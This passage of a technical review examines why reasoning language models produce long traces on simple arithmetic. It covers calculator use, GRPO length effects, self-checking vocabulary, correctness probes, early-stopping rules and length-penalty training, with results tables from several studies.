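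The main replies concern the large puzzles. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen points out that a Tower of Hanoi with n disks requires 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a complete list of moves soon exceeds a model's output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the river-crossing problem, but reports that models still had trouble at around eight disks when they worked through the tower in stages. These criticisms do not undermine the result for small puzzles.

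That result may not carry over to arithmetic. A standard model that solves a three-disk Tower of Hanoi writes all seven moves, so its answer contains the intermediate steps, whereas the answer to a multiplication contains none of the partial products. A small tower is also a textbook exercise that a model may remember. On the easiest school word problems that Zhang and colleagues tested, none of the eight Qwen3 models lost accuracy when reasoning was on.

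### Using a calculator instead

A calculator should make most of this working unnecessary. To multiply two numbers, the model only has to copy them into a request. The length of the request grows in proportion to the number of digits, whereas the number of digit products in written multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. A calculator shortens the working less for a list of 64 numbers, because the request has to repeat the whole list.

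Srivastava and colleagues gave 12 models a calculator and two tools for running code. All 12 became more accurate, but all 12 also used more tokens, with increases of between 25% and 135%. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Tokens without tools | Tokens with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 992 | 1,347 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 96.8% | 409 | 845 |
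| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 93.5% | 2,846 | 3,567 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8% | 89.7% | 313 | 678 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 83.1% | 379 | 892 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 74.6% | 6,066 | 8,234 |

The extra tokens suggest that the models often used the tools in addition to their usual working. For a short task such as comparing two numbers, a calculator request is also longer than the answer. The figures are averages, so they could hide savings on multiplication, where a calculator can help most. They also leave out the time a model spends waiting for a tool to respond.

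Models with a calculator don't always use it correctly. Small models often sent incomplete expressions, such as "45 * 67 * 89 *", or chose the wrong tool. Larger models more often wrote code with logic errors, such as sorting a list in the wrong order. On the Tower of Hanoi and a chessboard puzzle, tools raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points, but accuracy with tools fell by 23 to 37 points when the puzzles were made larger. A correct general program would solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks as well as with five, so the models can't have consistently relied on such programs.

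Phi-4-reasoning gained the fewest points per extra token of the six models. Even with tools and more than 8,000 tokens per problem, it scored lower than Phi-4 did without tools. A calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so most of the remaining errors must have come from problems where the model didn't use it, used it wrongly or failed to report the result in an acceptable form.

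## Why models keep reasoning after the answer, and what training changes

No model needs 900 tokens of reasoning to add 2 and 3, so most of what it writes on such a sum must be a result of its training. Developers usually train a reasoning model first to imitate written reasoning traces, and then with reinforcement learning. Both stages can lengthen the output, and researchers have also used both to shorten it.

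### Rewards that ignore length

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that DeepSeek's recipe for R1 rewarded only the final answer and its format, not the reasoning trace, so there was no penalty for a longer trace.

A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each problem several times and compares each response's reward, r_i, with the rest of its group:

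A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers 2 + 3 twice, once in 40 tokens and once in 900, and is right both times. Both rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are zero and training neither encourages nor discourages the longer response. Suppose that on a harder problem only the 900-token response is right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the long response has an advantage of +1 and the short one has −1, and training favours the long response.

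Training that rewards correctness alone favors longer traces only on problems where long responses are right more often than short ones, which are mostly hard problems. Traces for easy sums will also grow if the model generalizes the habit of writing longer ones.

One before-and-after comparison suggests that further training can lengthen responses to easier problems while shortening responses to harder ones. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. One was DeepScaleR-Preview, which its developers made by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model further reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. After this training, average length on GSM-Plus rose from 590 tokens to 1,358, and the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 79.4% to 85.4%. On the much harder AIME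 2024 competition, length fell from 14,195 tokens to 8,473, while accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. The developers limited response length during training, which may explain the fall, since long traces are most common on hard problems. Hu and colleagues also describe studies in which outputs first shrank and later grew during training.

### A formula that spares long wrong answers

The usual GRPO formula has a side effect on length. *Know When to Stop* gives the loss for a response y_i as

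L_i = −(1/|y_i|) · Σ_t min( ρ_t · A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 ± ε) · A_i )

|y_i| is the number of tokens in the response. For each token t, ρ_t compares its probability under the current model with its probability under a reference version, and the clip function keeps any one update small. The important part is the division by |y_i|, which spreads the response's advantage evenly over its tokens.

If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token response gets a weight of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token response gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token in the long response one-tenth as much. If two right responses have these lengths and equal advantages, training favors the short one, because each of its tokens gets ten times as much positive weight.

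The formula can explain why wrong answers get longer during training, but not why a model writes 900 tokens to answer 2 + 3 correctly. On a sum the model nearly always gets right, the formula slightly favours shorter answers. It could lengthen reasoning on easy sums only indirectly, through habits the model learns while failing at harder problems.

A corrected version called Dr. GRPO makes two changes. It replaces the response's own length with a constant, C, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation:

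L_i = −(1/C) · Σ_t min( ρ_t · A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 ± ε) · A_i )

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

The second change matters most for problems that are very easy or very hard. If 15 of 16 responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the single wrong response gets an advantage of −3.9 under the original formula and −0.94 under the corrected one.

*Know When to Stop* credits these changes with shortening wrong responses. In its own experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four sets of difficult mathematics problems was 58.1% with Dr. GRPO and 57.0% with ordinary GRPO. The difference is small, and none of the sets contains simple arithmetic problems.

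### Imitating long traces

Comparing the Phi-4 models roughly separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning on output length. Microsoft trained Phi-4 to imitate long written traces, producing Phi-4-reasoning, then added a short phase of reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On LLMThinkBench's arithmetic, almost 90% of the total increase in length came with the imitation stage.

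The vocabulary of self-checking has a similar history. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait", which often introduces a second look at a step, through the training of many open models. They counted its uses on MATH-500 problems before and after training:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
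| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitation of traces | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning on a model that already used the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from base models that hardly used the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed rare in 17 of the 18. It became common in 13 of 14 models trained on traces. Reinforcement learning can still make a model use "wait" much more often if it already uses the word. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the Olmo-3 model in the last row went from 4.62 uses per 1,000 tokens to 17.10.

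The count measures how often a word appears, not how long a trace is. A model can also check its work without using that word. One model trained on traces rarely wrote "wait" but began many sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares two Olmo-3 models built from the same base. One was fine-tuned on reasoning traces and the other on ordinary instructions, and neither had yet had any reinforcement learning. The reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and expressed uncertainty in 33.1%, compared with 1.0% on both measures for the instruction version.

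According to research that Hu and colleagues review, reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has, but training on traces that include reflection makes the model's first attempt more accurate. If so, some of the redundant checking on easy sums is a side effect of useful training, and deleting the checks from the data could lower accuracy.

### Size and training in the Olmo-3 family

In September 2026, Shim and colleagues compared supervised and reinforcement-trained Olmo-3 models on GSM-Plus. At both model sizes, the reinforcement-trained models used more tokens and were only modestly more accurate. The smaller models also used more tokens than the larger ones and scored well below them. The paper's text gives the model sizes as 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the caption of the results chart gives 1.5 and 7 billion. The chart also has no printed values, so the direction of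 the differences is more useful than any estimate of their magnitude.

Shim and colleagues attribute the extra length to a reward that ignores length and to the absence of a KL penalty, a term that keeps a model close to its starting point during training. Their comparison tests neither explanation. Kou and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty on a base model that already used "wait", and the word did not become more frequent. Removing the penalty is evidently not enough to make a model use "wait" more often, although it could still affect length.

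How response length changes with model size also depends on the model family. Two DeepSeek-R1 models fit the Olmo-3 pattern on GSM-Plus. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 590 tokens and reached 79.4% accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter model used 521 tokens and reached 87.6%. The pattern doesn't hold in LLMThinkBench's results, where Qwen3-14B wrote more than both the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote about half as much as the larger Phi-4-reasoning.

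Small models may use more tokens on average partly because they sometimes get stuck repeating an answer. In one GSM-Plus problem, a comet returns every 75 years and Bill sees it for the second time at 90, so he first saw it at 15. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached 15, then restated it repeatedly before giving it as the final answer after 32,206 tokens. Even a few responses this long can raise an average considerably.

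### Signs that the model already has the answer

A model that repeats a correct answer hundreds of times might have no internal sign that the answer is right, or might have one that doesn't affect when it stops. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a sign in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model mark the intermediate answer in each part as right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict that mark from the activations at the end of the part.

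On GSM8K, a probe for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had an AUC of 0.82. This means it ranked a random correct intermediate answer above a random incorrect one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were also well calibrated, with predicted and actual accuracy differing by an average of 1 to 5 percentage points across six models. A probe trained on MATH problems did just as well on GSM8K, with an AUC of 0.83.

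The probe could detect some of this information before the model had written the answer. On MATH problems, it was right about 65% of the time when applied a tenth of the way through a part, compared with 79% at its best. A probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse, so training on long traces may strengthen the signal.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped traces as soon as the probe's score was high enough, which saved up to 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. The model had evidently kept reasoning in many cases where its activations already indicated a right answer.

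Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a probe to estimate four probabilities:

- that the current answer is right
- that the final answer will be right
- that a right answer will appear at some later point
- that the current answer will also be the final one

A model should keep reasoning if its current answer is probably wrong but a right one is likely to appear later. If a right answer is unlikely to appear at all, continuing would probably waste tokens.

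Averaged over five test sets, their stopping rule saved 41% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for Olmo-3-7B-Think without lowering accuracy. The test sets were MATH-500 and other competition or examination problems, so the savings on simple sums could be quite different. The reported savings also come from the best trade-offs found on the test problems themselves, so a stopping threshold fixed in advance might save a little less.

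*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes two simpler rules that use the model's trial answers instead of its activations. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops when consecutive answers agree. DEER prompts for one whenever the model writes a word such as "wait", and stops if the model assigns that answer a high probability. DEER's weakness is the model's overconfidence, which is worst for wrong answers and grows as the trace gets longer. On problems similar to those used to train their probe, Ni and colleagues found that DEER saved 13% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens at full accuracy, while the best version of their own rule saved 47%.

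The word "wait" is itself a poor signal that something is wrong. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo-3 models a series of correct steps, and a copy of the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded how often the model expressed doubt within two sentences. They summarised the results with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

H is the rate of doubt after an error, F is the rate after correct steps, and z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means doubt distinguishes errors from correct steps more reliably. A lower c means doubt appears more readily in both cases. Reinforcement learning raised d′ and lowered c in the Olmo-3 model, so doubt became more common after errors but also after correct steps.

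False alarms matter most on easy sums because there are so few errors to catch. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a model that expresses doubt after 90% of errors and 30% of correct steps would raise about 30 false alarms for each error it catches. The same rates would be much less wasteful on a problem where a third of the steps are wrong.

*Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuing a trace at words like "wait" raises accuracy if the model has not yet found the right answer and lowers it if it has. The experiment used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 200 MATH-500 questions. The direction of both effects is almost guaranteed, because further reasoning can't make a wrong answer less accurate or a right one more accurate. The result supports stopping at the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model would do better with fewer checks overall.

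### Training on the model's own shorter responses

Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own output, in three steps:

1. They took the model's correct responses from ten attempts at each training problem.
2. They cut each of these responses after the second solution that reached the correct answer, which left one confirming check, and kept the shortest result.
3. They paired this short version with the longest of the original responses. A method called SimPO then made the short version more likely and the long one less likely.

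The results before and after were:

| Test set | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary word problems) | 96.9% → 96.8% | 742 → 382 | 48.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 94.8% → 96.0% | 773 → 417 | 46.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 93.0% → 92.8% | 2,408 → 1,331 | 44.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6% → 59.1% | 3,228 → 2,086 | 35.4% |
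| AIME 2024 (difficult competition) | 46.7% → 43.3% | 9,481 → 5,155 | 45.6% |

Chen and colleagues' introduction reports a 48.6% reduction on MATH500, but that figure matches the ASDIV row. The reduction calculated from their MATH500 counts is 44.7%.

This is good evidence that nearly half of the model's text on grade-school problems was unnecessary. Accuracy on ASDIV barely moved, and the gain on GSM8K is small enough to be chance. The evidence is weaker for hard problems because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The drop there is a single problem, and a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

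Keeping one check seems to have helped accuracy. When Chen and colleagues cut each response at its first correct solution, length on MATH500 fell further, to 1,016 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 91.0%. Training also shortened responses more when it contrasted short responses with long ones. Fine-tuning on the shortest complete responses reduced length by only 2%, while SimPO, which used the same short responses and the longest ones as negative examples, reduced it by 22%.

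Even after retraining, the model used more than twice as many tokens on ASDIV as Llama-3.3-70B.

### Adding a price for length

Another approach is to change the reward itself. *Know When to Stop* tests a simple bonus for short correct responses:

Bonus = β · (l_min / l_i)

Here l_i is the length of the response, l_min is the length of the shortest correct response to the same problem, and β is 0.2. If two correct responses have 400 and 800 tokens, their rewards become 1.2 and 1.1, so training favours the shorter one. Wrong responses get no bonus, so shortening a wrong response doesn't raise its reward.

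Compared with GRPO alone, the bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.8% to 58.5% but raised it on another set from 53.3% to 56.6%. The average over all four sets hardly changed.

Methods that put pressure on length in different ways can have very different effects on accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three of them on MATH-500:

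| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92%, 4,406 tokens | 89%, 5,497 tokens |
| ThinkPrune | 91%, 1,781 tokens | 93%, 1,061 tokens |
| GLP | 91%, 855 tokens | 90%, 893 tokens |
| LCPO-Exact, target of 3,000 tokens | 87%, 2,687 tokens | 87%, 2,474 tokens |
| LCPO-Exact, target of 512 tokens | 68%, 347 tokens | 69%, 436 tokens |

GLP shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 84% with no loss of accuracy. LCPO-Exact, with a 3,000-token target, produced much longer traces but was less accurate, probably because it trains the model to match a requested length whether the problem is easy or hard. A 512-token target leaves too few tokens for hard problems, and the two models lost 24 and 20 points of accuracy at that setting.

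MATH-500 is harder than school arithmetic. Shim and colleagues report results on easier problems for three methods applied to the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. ThinkPrune tightens a token limit in stages, Laser-DE rewards correct answers that stay under a length target, and LC-R1 trains the model to leave out reasoning the answer doesn't need. In the table, GSM-Plus accuracy is the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts, and MATH-500 accuracy is for a single attempt.

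| Model | GSM-Plus | MATH-500, easiest level | MATH-500, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4%, 590 tokens | 92.1%, 1,199 tokens | 71.0%, 6,830 tokens |
| ThinkPrune | 81.8%, 609 tokens | 93.0%, 770 tokens | 66.6%, 3,068 tokens |
| Laser-DE | 80.1%, 562 tokens | 91.2%, 898 tokens | 69.6%, 4,056 tokens |
| LC-R1 | 79.0%, 546 tokens | 90.2%, 626 tokens | 59.3%, 3,880 tokens |

On the grade-school problems, none of the three methods changed average length by more than 8%. There was room for a larger cut, because a conventional Qwen2.5 mathematics model of the same size solved 84.3% of them with 360 tokens. The methods had much more effect on competition problems. At the easiest level, they cut token use by 25% to 48% and changed accuracy by two points or less. At the hardest level, LC-R1 lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. The smaller losses for ThinkPrune and Laser-DE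 could be noise, since scores varied by several points from run to run.

### Training the model to choose whether to reason

Some methods train a single model to choose between writing a reasoning trace and answering directly. A model with a strong habit of reasoning almost never answers directly, so training has few direct answers to reward. AdaptThink and When2Think solve this by forcing each option in half of the training attempts.

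When2Think, the method that Shim and colleagues propose, also adjusts the price of reasoning to the problem. A reference model first attempts each problem several times. The reward for a new response is then

r = V · (1 + λδ) − α

λ = exp(−α · T / τ) with a trace, or λ = 1 without one

V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the response's length, and τ is the average length of the reference responses. The term α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate, so it is higher for easier problems. The term δ sets the size of the brevity bonus.

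With δ = 0.05, on a problem that the reference model always solves, a correct direct answer receives a reward of 0.150, and a correct answer with a trace of average length receives 0.120, a difference of 0.030. If the reference model solves the problem only a fifth of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.008. In either case, a wrong answer lowers the reward by at least one point, so the model should stop reasoning only where doing so rarely causes a wrong answer.

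Three methods of this kind had the following results on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Model | GSM-Plus | MATH-500, easiest level | MATH-500, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4%, 590 tokens | 92.1%, 1,199 tokens | 71.0%, 6,830 tokens |
| AdaptThink | 83.6%, 716 tokens | 94.4%, 512 tokens | 65.2%, 2,525 tokens |
| Thinkless | 85.8%, 1,799 tokens | 95.8%, 1,374 tokens | 71.3%, 5,668 tokens |
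| When2Think | 85.7%, 1,052 tokens | 95.8%, 619 tokens | 70.7%, 4,554 tokens |

When2Think cut output length by roughly half at the easiest level of MATH-500 and by a third at the hardest, with no clear loss of accuracy. It wrote a reasoning trace for about a fifth of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. AdaptThink cut length more, but its accuracy fell by almost six points at the hardest level, apparently because it answered too many difficult problems directly.

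On GSM-Plus, all three methods made this small model more accurate but more verbose. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, When2Think raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.3% and reduced length from 521 tokens to 460. Some of the smaller model's additional tokens were probably useful, but these totals don't distinguish them from the rest.

Direct answers, which skip the reasoning trace, can still be long. When2Think's averaged 538 tokens on GSM-Plus. In one problem, a dog digs 84 holes and then six more each night while its owner fills in nine a day, and the task is to find how many weeks the owner needs to fill them all. The model left its trace empty and correctly answered four weeks, but its visible solution took 625 tokens and included an unnecessary conversion of the total digging time into days. The original model wrote 8,837 tokens on the same problem and incorrectly answered eight weeks.

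### Effort settings in current models

Commercial models give users some control over how much reasoning the model does. Raschka counts five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. If someone sends only simple sums, a fixed low setting works well for nearly all of them. With a mixture of problems, the user has to guess in advance which ones need more reasoning, unless the model adjusts within the setting, as Claude can by skipping the reasoning trace on simple questions.

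Some newer open models express doubt less often on competition problems, as measured by how often they write "wait". On MATH-500, Kou and colleagues counted 0.91 uses per 1,000 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 3.93 in the older Qwen3-8B. In Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B, the rate fell from 1.41 to 0.44 between two versions while accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.8%. A lower rate may accompany shorter traces but doesn't establish that they are shorter, since a model can use the word less and still write as much.
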